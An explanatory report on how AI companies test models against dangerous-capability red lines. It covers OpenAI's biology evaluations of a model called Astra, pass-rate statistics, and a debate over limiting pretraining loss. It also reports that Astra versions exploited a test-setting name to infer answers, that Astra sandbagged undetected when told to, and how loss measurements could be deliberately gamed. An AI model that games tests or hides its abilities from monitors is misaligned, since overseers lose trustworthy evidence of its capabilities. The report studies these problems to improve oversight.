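| Test | Questions | Cutoff | Basis for the cutoff | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 36 virology experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 19 scientists with PhDs | 41.4% | 45.4% |
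| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 12 scientists with PhDs | 48.4% | 63.5% |

A cutoff at the 80th percentile of experts is a convention. The red line is about how much a model helps a novice, and a model that is only as good as an average expert might still help a lot. The average virologist scored 22.1% on the virology test, so a cutoff based on the average would have been about nine points lower.

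The last column is there because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, which lowers the raw score even if the model knows the answers. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success, which gives an upper limit on what the model could have scored. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's raw score is 38 correct answers out of 60, ten below the cutoff, but its adjusted score is 54, six above it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Its method would give 38 out of 44 on this test, or 86%, which is above the cutoff by a small enough margin that chance could explain the difference.

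With refusals counted as successes, Astra scored above the cutoff on three of the four tests. OpenAI thinks two of those three, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated, and is considering retiring them. Without them, Astra would be above the cutoff on one test and below it on the other. OpenAI decides such cases by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", because its framework has no formula for them. As a precaution, the company decided to treat Astra as High, and said further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. Under the framework, a High model needs strong safeguards against misuse before release.

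An outsider can follow this reasoning and disagree with any part of it, which is a strength of the system card. But the final decision depends at least as much on OpenAI's choices about obstacles, experts and refusals as on Astra's answers.

### What a pass rate can prove

Suppose a regulator decides that a model crosses a red line if it can complete at least half of all tasks of a certain kind. An evaluator picks 100 such tasks at random, and the model passes 46. The uncertainty in this result depends on the standard error,

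standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks. Here it is about 0.05, or five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from about 36% to 56%. The model's true pass rate could be on either side of 50%, so the test has not settled the question.

To rule the capability out, the regulator only needs to be confident that the true rate is below the 50% cutoff, so it can use a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the pass rate plus 1.645 standard errors. With 41 passes out of 100, the upper bound is 49.1%, just under the cutoff. With 42 passes it is 50.1%, so the capability can't be ruled out. To rule the capability in, the regulator subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the pass rate, and the result has to be above 50%.

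| Tasks | Passes that rule the capability out | Undecided | Passes that rule it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 or fewer | 42 to 58 | 59 or more |
| 400 | 183 or fewer | 184 to 216 | 217 or more |

Using four times as many tasks roughly halves the margin, from 9 percentage points to a little over 4. This especially helps harmless models. A model with a true pass rate of 45% is below the line, but it would have only about a one in four chance of clearing a 100-task test, which requires passing 41 or fewer tasks. With 400 tasks, that chance rises to almost two in three.

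ProtocolQA was the only test where Astra scored below the cutoff, and the same calculation shows that the margin was narrow. Astra's adjusted score of 45.4% amounts to 49 of 108 questions, and the one-sided upper bound is 53.2%, just under the 54% cutoff. With one more success, the bound would have been 54.2%, and the test would no longer have ruled anything out. This calculation treats the cutoff as exact, although the cutoff is based on only 19 people.

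These formulas use the normal approximation, which works badly for pass rates near zero. That is a problem for the strictest red lines, under which a model must never do something. If a model fails all 100 tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. An attacker with 100 tries at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testing can therefore show that success is rare but not that it is impossible, however many times the model fails.

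### Guard bands and the burden of proof

Engineers handle uncertain measurements with a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the measured value that triggers action. For example, if a metal shaft must be no thicker than 10 mm and the gauge could be wrong by 0.02 mm, a cautious factory accepts only shafts that measure 9.98 mm or less. It throws away some good shafts but sells very few bad ones.

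The margin can also go on the other side. A police officer whose radar gun could be wrong by 3 km/h might fine only drivers measured at more than 103 km/h in a 100 km/h zone. Some speeding drivers will escape, but the officer will rarely fine one who wasn't speeding. JCGM 106, an international guide to measurement uncertainty in conformity testing, calls the factory's method guarded acceptance and the officer's guarded rejection. Under ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts, the margin normally counts against whoever has the burden of proof. A supplier must show a part is inside the limit by more than the uncertainty, and a customer who rejects the part must show it is outside by more than the uncertainty.

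Under the same principle, a model that passes 46 of 100 tasks could face opposite decisions. If the developer must prove that the model is below the 50% line, safeguards are required from 42 passes, so this model needs them. If the regulator must prove that the model is above the line, they are required only from 59. The law therefore has to set the burden of proof as well as the line. Putting the burden on developers is easier to justify for a filter than for a limit.

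AI companies have tried guard bands but found it hard to decide how wide to make them. Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer before a capability threshold. The company dropped that figure in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to establish how large the buffer should be.

Google uses "alert thresholds", which should go off early enough that a model doesn't reach a critical capability before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level therefore has to cover expected progress as well as measurement error. If a model sets off an alert but Google concludes that it is still far from the critical level, Google may update the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets a company move the threshold whenever a model reaches it.

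Anthropic's biology safeguards are an example of caution getting in the way of legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocks were false positives. The model still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can help both medicine and weapons-making. The safety margin in this case was in the safeguards rather than in a capability test.

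### Errors that more tasks do not cure

The standard error measures only the luck involved in drawing one set of tasks rather than another. It also assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often aren't. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, but they come from 52 laboratory procedures, with three questions about each. A model that understands a procedure is likely to do well on all three. If *m* is the number of questions per procedure and *r* is the correlation between answers about the same procedure, the test is worth

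*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent questions. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, the 156 questions are worth only 78. The 95% interval around Astra's raw score of 48.4% then widens from 41–56% to 37–60%, and its lower end is barely above the 36.4% cutoff. Writing more questions about the same 52 procedures would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, the test would be worth at most 104 independent questions, so OpenAI would need more procedures.

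The cutoff also has its own error, which adding more questions would not remove. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people, so a different 12 could easily have given a cutoff several points higher or lower.

Weak elicitation is a more serious problem. Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, for example with better instructions, software tools or extra training. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, because attackers may later find better methods. Its framework calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. For the four High tests, OpenAI instead adjusted the scores for refusals. This is cautious, but it cannot show which refused questions the model would have answered correctly.

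One of the tests that OpenAI has now retired shows how elicitation can go wrong. In each task, the model saw five candidate proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the model wasn't told how many. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.6%, while Astra scored 0%, as did a version of Astra that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. Picking one protein at random in each task would have scored about 20%. Since Astra is the stronger model, its zero probably reflects how it approached the task rather than its knowledge of biology. Adding more tasks of the same kind would have made the score more precise without making it a better measure of that knowledge.

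Models can also recognise that they are in a test. OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of Astra used the name of a setting in the test software, which included "single_true", to work out how many proteins would bind. That clue could only raise a score. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, is the greater worry for a red line. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could follow instructions about what to put in its written reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes that reasoning a less reliable way to catch sandbagging. This evidence comes mainly from tests in which the model was told to hide something, and does not show that Astra sandbagged the biology tests. But if a model recognises one test in a set, it will probably recognise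 the others, so adding more tests to the set would not help.

A test can also be too easy to rule a capability out. If a task is easier than making a weapon, failing it is good evidence that the model can't help much. Passing it proves little, because the model might still fail at the harder steps. As models improve, they pass more of these easy tests, so companies lose their simplest evidence of safety without gaining proof of danger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test based on known software flaws, even on its lowest reasoning setting. Memory partly explains the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered another published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI learned more from a new version with flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did well on that too, and found two previously unreported flaws.

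For its higher "Critical" biological threshold, which concerns novel threats, OpenAI relied on Astra missing the cutoff on all four tests of biological prediction it was given, such as predicting how changes to a protein would affect its function. On the protein test, Astra scored 0.40 against a cutoff of 0.60. OpenAI argues that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited ability at the harder task. That reasoning is sound if both tasks need the same skills. But OpenAI based the cutoffs for three of the tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that each of the three was difficult to set.

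### The precautionary decision of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic could not determine whether one of its models had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Since the previous October, the policy had also put the burden of proof on the company to show that each model was far enough from the capability thresholds.

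Anthropic could not make that case for Claude Opus 4. In one small trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with the model's help, while a group with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. It released Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for ways around the protections, and tighter security for the model itself.

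The decision followed from where the policy had put the burden of proof, and it is the clearest case of a company acting cautiously on an uncertain result. However, eight days before the release, Anthropic had made the stricter standard somewhat easier to meet by removing protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security requirements. It argued that the biological risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected it.

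Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that reach either of its biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The broader demand, that a developer make a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it expects to meet this standard for known weapons but cannot guarantee it, and cannot commit to following all its industry recommendations on its own.

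Anthropic judges that its most capable models have since crossed the lower threshold, so the difficult question is now whether they have crossed the higher one, for novel weapons. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September 2026, it reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

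The answer also depends on how Anthropic words the line. In March 2025, its higher threshold covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Since a revision in May 2026, a model must be able to replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be only hundreds. Anthropic made the change to match the threat it was most worried about. It thinks Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might have crossed the 2025 line, but it does not cross the current one.

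An article on gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement create a bias towards concluding that a model has not crossed a line, and that intermediate warning levels would correct this bias. Google's new lower threshold is a step in that direction. Anthropic has instead reduced its dependence on an exact answer by varying who can use the model. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

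OpenAI took a similar precaution over hacking in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities". It tightened its security and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

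## Could a model's prediction error serve as a shared limit?

Even after many tests, Anthropic and OpenAI could not always tell whether a model had crossed a red line. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits tied to a model's average error at predicting text after pretraining, which they can measure more exactly. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures and argued that this error would make a poor limit by itself. Companies would promise not to go past the number, so it would be a limit rather than a filter, and mistakes in it would have serious consequences.

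### What the number measures

Before each token (word fragment) in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text of *N* tokens is

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*,

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e*^loss, so "log-perplexity", the term OpenAI uses, is another name for loss.

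Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is about 1.15 and the perplexity about 3.2, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Evaluators use text that the model did not see in training.

A good predictor is also a good compressor, since a program can store predictable text in less space. If a model's loss is 0.325 bits per byte of text, a program using its predictions could shrink a one-megabyte file to about 41 kilobytes. To predict text that well, a model has to learn many regularities, from grammar to how computer programs work.

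### Pachocki's case

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. He sees better compression as the main way that surprising new capabilities emerge, so he thinks companies should track it directly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports that Pachocki also argues that loss, a measure of prediction error, has remained a reliable gauge while benchmarks became outdated within months.

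Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for the first time, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are losses per token, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 37%, the model at 0.76 gave it about 47%, and a model between 0.68 and 0.70 would give it about 50%.

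OpenAI's chief scientist proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One advance he would consider sufficient is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in a model's written reasoning. He expects such methods to get worse as models improve, and models to recognise tests more often. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

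He also wrote that he did not know which capabilities would appear in the 0.68–0.70 window. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki therefore has no evidence that a model at 0.69 would be dangerous and one at 0.72 safe. A limit at 0.70 would be a precaution against unknown dangers, unlike a red line, which is defined by a particular danger.

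OpenAI could reach that window soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A company whose model has a loss of 0.76 would enter the window in about five months at the recent rate, or in almost three years at the earlier one.

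The earlier rate combines an initial drop with a long plateau. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If companies had set a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but barely affected OpenAI's other leading models until 2026. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models.

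The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits it used little test text.

### Why companies' figures are hard to compare

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ between companies and models. GPT-3 had about 50,000 distinct tokens to choose from and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer predictions to make, but each is harder.

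Loss per token can rank two models in the wrong order if their tokens differ in length. Suppose two companies test their models on the same file of 1,200 bytes. The first company's tokens average 4 bytes, so its model makes 300 predictions. With a loss of 0.90 per token, its total error is 270 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The second company's tokens average 3 bytes, so its model makes 400 predictions. With a loss of 0.75 per token, its total error is 300 nats, so it predicts the file less well despite its lower loss per token.

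Dividing by the length of the text corrects this:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (average bytes per token × ln 2).

The first model scores 0.325 bits per byte and the second 0.361. With a per-token limit of 0.80, the second model, which is the worse predictor, would be over the limit and the first would be under it.

David Manheim raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), published the same day as Pachocki's essay. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Three people who responded for OpenAI's side said that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the arithmetic, but Manheim also objected to the procedure. He argued that companies acting in good faith should not leave their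 competitors to explain why a proposed rule needs correcting to be fair.

Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the company's own curve. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens, so its tokens tend to be longer. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o would look like a worse predictor than it is, and some of the plateau after GPT-4 would not be real. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so it would not explain why loss began to fall faster in 2026.

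Companies would also have to agree on which text to test their models on. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its internal source code. Competitors can't repeat the test without that code, and Kaplan notes that only the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable. Ord also pointed out that developers now train their models more heavily on code. A model could therefore improve on OpenAI's test without getting better at predicting other text.

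In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov measured open-weight models' loss on mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results were strongly correlated, and he concluded that Ord's concern about code probably doesn't matter much. But each mixture combined three datasets, and the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. OpenAI's figures come from one small dataset, so they may be less reliable than Ivanov's.

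### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's essay and called loss an "excellent research tool". For example, a developer can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using loss as a limit is that it misses everything a model learns through reinforcement learning.

He supported this by comparing OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary, lists the values.

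| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

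*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, and his figures support it. A model with a very low loss is probably capable, so a filter based on loss would produce few false positives. But a model with a higher loss may be just as capable after enough reinforcement learning. This is a serious weakness in a limit, which is supposed to hold capability down.

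Outsiders can't fully check the scores on Anthropic's index because most of its benchmarks are internal. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software for the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index places internal and public benchmarks on one scale. However, few results connect the two kinds, so the scores are not directly comparable with those on the public index.

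Kaplan's OpenAI examples also come from the period when loss was least informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The gains were clearest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. GPT-4o came before that jump and o3 after it. Since early 2026 OpenAI's loss has been falling quickly again, so a limit on loss would restrict the company more now than it would have in 2024.

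His second objection is that companies could raise a model's prediction error without weakening the model. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he thinks this would cost them almost nothing.

The third is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which its models practice tasks. If a task rewards the wrong behavior, the model learns that behavior. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. A limit on loss could therefore slow progress in capability while making models less safe. Kaplan described his evidence as preliminary, so the size of this effect is unknown.

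### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add three measures. The first is a model's overall capability after all training, measured with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second is how well the model can evade the systems that monitor it, and the third is how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results for models that nobody else can use. Kaplan thinks these measures could support a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company would wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research.

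These measures are closer to what worries both companies. Pachocki wants to stop until people can monitor AI behavior, and a test of whether models can evade monitors addresses that directly, while loss doesn't. But the measures would be much harder than loss to turn into a common rule. Companies would have to agree on benchmarks for the index, a way to test evasion and a unit for the speed of research, and then decide what to do when the measures give conflicting results. Mowshowitz had complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative. Four days later Kaplan named several, but he didn't reduce them to one number that companies could adopt immediately.

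Loss does have an advantage over training compute, the older single number. A company that learns to use compute more efficiently can build a better model without using more of it, but the better model will have a lower loss. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, revealed on the day of Kaplan's post that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, often far less. These included models that were the most capable of their time, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made this argument about efficiency in an X post quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase (2026), but doubted that loss was exactly the right measure for a limit.

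For forecasting, the advantage is less clear. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicted benchmark results directly from the training budget, which extrapolated better than the usual method of predicting loss from the budget and then benchmark results from loss. But the study kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, whereas a shared limit would have to cover companies that train their models in very different ways.

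### How fast models improve at the same loss

Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on loss would slow progress. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He then fitted the equation

index score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date,

where the index is Epoch AI's public one and the loss is that of the pretrained model, corrected for differences between tokenizers. The coefficient *c* shows how much scores rise each year among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

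The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as progress overall (6.9 ÷ 13.3), with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result changed little when Ivanov used different kinds of text. It changed more when he used models from only one company, but stayed within the error bars.

The equation fits well, with an R² of 0.90, meaning it accounts for 90% of the variation in index scores. The fit isn't due to loss alone, because the equation also uses release dates. A high R² is also easier to get when models vary widely in size, and here the largest has over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. The fit doesn't show that loss could distinguish two leading models of similar strength, which a limit would have to do.

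If the result applied to leading companies, a limit on loss would roughly halve the speed of progress, and companies would need 23 months to make the gains that now take a year. For example, if the best model scored 150 when the limit began, the best model two years later would score about 164 under the limit, compared with about 177 without it.

Ivanov's data cannot establish his claim that a limit could "at most" halve the speed of progress. Companies in his sample were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would move staff and compute to post-training, and models with the same loss might improve faster than 6.9 points a year. But the gains from post-training might run out without better pretrained models to build on, and then the limit would slow progress by more than half. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for closed models or under a limit.

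The sample also leaves out the first switch from ordinary to reasoning models, because every model in it can already reason. In Kaplan's figures, that switch and the work that followed raised OpenAI's score by 22 points at almost the same loss. Another such invention during a pause would not show up in a trend like Ivanov's until it had happened.

Ivanov points out that halving the speed would still be better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount. But his estimate suggests that a limit on loss would not hold capability steady until better monitoring arrives.

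### How to fail a prediction test on purpose

An extremely capable model can still have an infinite loss. If it gives a token a probability of zero and that token appears in the test, the loss formula includes −ln 0, which is infinite. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, as do Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

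Auditors would notice that trick, but a milder version could still work. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.75 and the limit is 0.80. Its developer trains it to give almost no probability to some rare tokens that make up 1% of the test text. If its average loss on those tokens rises by 10, its overall loss rises by 0.10 to 0.85, and it passes. That increase is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, yet the model could be almost as useful as before.

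Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. In the example, a small amount of training on normal text would probably restore the missing tokens and bring the loss back down. It would be harder for auditors to handle cases where they couldn't tell whether the company was cheating. A developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to change its tokenizer, and either change could affect the measured loss.

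In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities that matter. Manheim agreed that a company could easily sabotage its result on a known dataset, but thought loss was still harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives. A third party could make sabotage harder by keeping the test text secret, and companies could still estimate their results by testing on similar text of their own.

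Accidental leaks of the test text matter less here than for benchmarks. A model that has seen the text will predict it better and come closer to the limit, so a company has good reason to keep the text out of its training data.

### Progress that waits behind a limit

A limit would stop companies from training models with a lower loss, but not from discovering how to do it. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. If companies stopped at a loss of 0.76 for six months while their research continued at the 2026 rate, the first new model after the limit ended could have a loss of about 0.68. That drop would cross nearly all of Pachocki's window at once, and nobody would have had a chance to study the models in between.

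Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods. Stein-Perlman expects that the pause would probably end abruptly if China obtained them. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train models.

Larsen and colleagues would add restrictions on research into better pretraining methods. Stein-Perlman would rather limit the compute available to companies, or make them wait before deploying new models. But Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. If companies had to move compute away from improving AI, they could move it back later, and if they had to delay deployment, they would build up capable, unreleased models. An overhang makes a pause harmful overall only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

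### Starting with an imperfect number

According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself acknowledged several of these problems: the difficulty of comparing companies, the gap between loss and practical safety tests, advances outside pretraining, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. He also asked for limits that combined perplexity with other measurements, so some of the criticism applies to a simpler proposal than the one he made. But those other measurements remain unspecified, so loss is the only part of the proposal that anyone can evaluate.

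Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss alone if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think such a party could create a shared test dataset fairly easily. Auditors would probably notice serious cheating, and companies could then amend the standard. The limit might distract from better rules, but Larsen and colleagues think a working agreement would more likely make it easier to restrict post-training later. Ajeya Cotra of METR also called perplexity a natural measure for many possible agreements to slow AI development.

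The proposal has already made useful information public. Companies rarely publish their losses, and Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, as OpenAI had. He argued that the figures would be useful even if they were not comparable at first, because the change in each company's loss over time matters most. Anthropic then published its curve, including three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Outsiders could see before the November model's release that it had a much lower loss than earlier models.

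Disclosing prediction error requires much less standardization than limiting it. Outsiders can see whether one company's progress is speeding up if the same test is repeated on each of its models. A common limit would require every company to use the same text, even if it allowed each one a fixed improvement on its own best model, because a fall of 0.05 on source code may represent more or less progress than the same fall on news articles. Someone would also have to enforce the limit. Companies could start publishing comparable losses now and agree on the limit later, but at OpenAI's recent rate of progress they would have only months before a model reached the window that Pachocki is worried about.

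## Do simple measures predict worse than complex ones in other regulated fields?

Simple measures sometimes predict better than complex ones. In the financial crisis of 2007–2009, a bank's capital as a share of its total assets predicted its failure better than a ratio that adjusted for risk. But in liver transplantation, a formula based on three blood tests worked better than the cruder rules it replaced. Researchers could compare these measures because there were enough bank failures and patient deaths to test them against. AI regulators have no such record for catastrophic harm, so they can draw only limited lessons from either case.

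### Two ways to measure a bank's capital

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio divides the same capital by a total in which safer assets count for less. Under Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, a company loan counted at full value, a mortgage at half and the safest assets at zero. Banks needed capital worth at least 8% of the weighted total.

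Two hypothetical banks show how the ratios can disagree.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Company loans (weight 100%) | £100 billion | None |
| Mortgages (weight 50%) | None | £80 billion |
| Government bonds (weight 0%) | None | £20 billion |
| Capital | £7 billion | £4 billion |
| Leverage ratio | 7% | 4% |
| Risk-weighted assets | £100 billion | £40 billion |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 7% | 10% |

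Bank B clears the 8% minimum and Bank A misses it, although A has £3 billion more capital. If mortgages and government bonds are as safe as their risk weights assume, the risk-weighted ratio is the better measure. But if B's mortgages lose 5% of their value, B loses £4 billion and has no capital left. A 5% loss on A's loans would leave A with £2 billion of capital.

In 2004 a second agreement, Basel II, encouraged banks to estimate risk with their own models. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) noted that the rules had grown from 30 pages in the first agreement to 347 in the second, and that the number of calculations for a large bank had risen from single figures to several million. They also cited Barclays research in which more than half of investors did not understand or trust banks' risk weights.

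### Which ratio predicted the failures?

Haldane and Madouros compared the leverage ratios and risk-weighted ratios of about 100 banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Thirty-seven later collapsed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the leverage ratios of these 37 banks averaged 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. Their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from the survivors'.

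In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) studied 116 large banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed. For each ratio, they looked for the cutoff that best separated failed banks from survivors, giving equal weight to the hit rate (the share of failed banks below the cutoff) and the false alarm rate (the share of survivors below it).

| | Median of failed banks | Median of survivors | Best cutoff | Hit rate minus false alarm rate |
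|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | 4.15% | About 39 points |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | 8.72% | About 22 points |

The best cutoff for the risk-weighted ratio was higher than the typical survivor's ratio, so it gave false alarms for more than half of the survivors. The leverage cutoff did better. It caught 74% of the 42 failures and gave false alarms for 35% of the 74 survivors, which means about 31 correct warnings, 11 missed failures and 26 false alarms.

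For example, UBS had a leverage ratio of only 1.7% at the end of 2006 and later needed substantial support from the Swiss authorities. Wachovia, an American bank, had a ratio of 5.6%, well above the cutoff, but it owned a lot of risky subprime mortgages and failed. Its ratio didn't reflect that risk because the leverage ratio treats a subprime mortgage and a government bond alike.

After choosing a measure, regulators still have to decide where to set the threshold. Haldane and Madouros calculated that a leverage cutoff of about 4% would have minimised the two kinds of error together, but that protecting the largest banks from failure would have required more than 7%. The next international agreement, Basel III, set the minimum at 3%.

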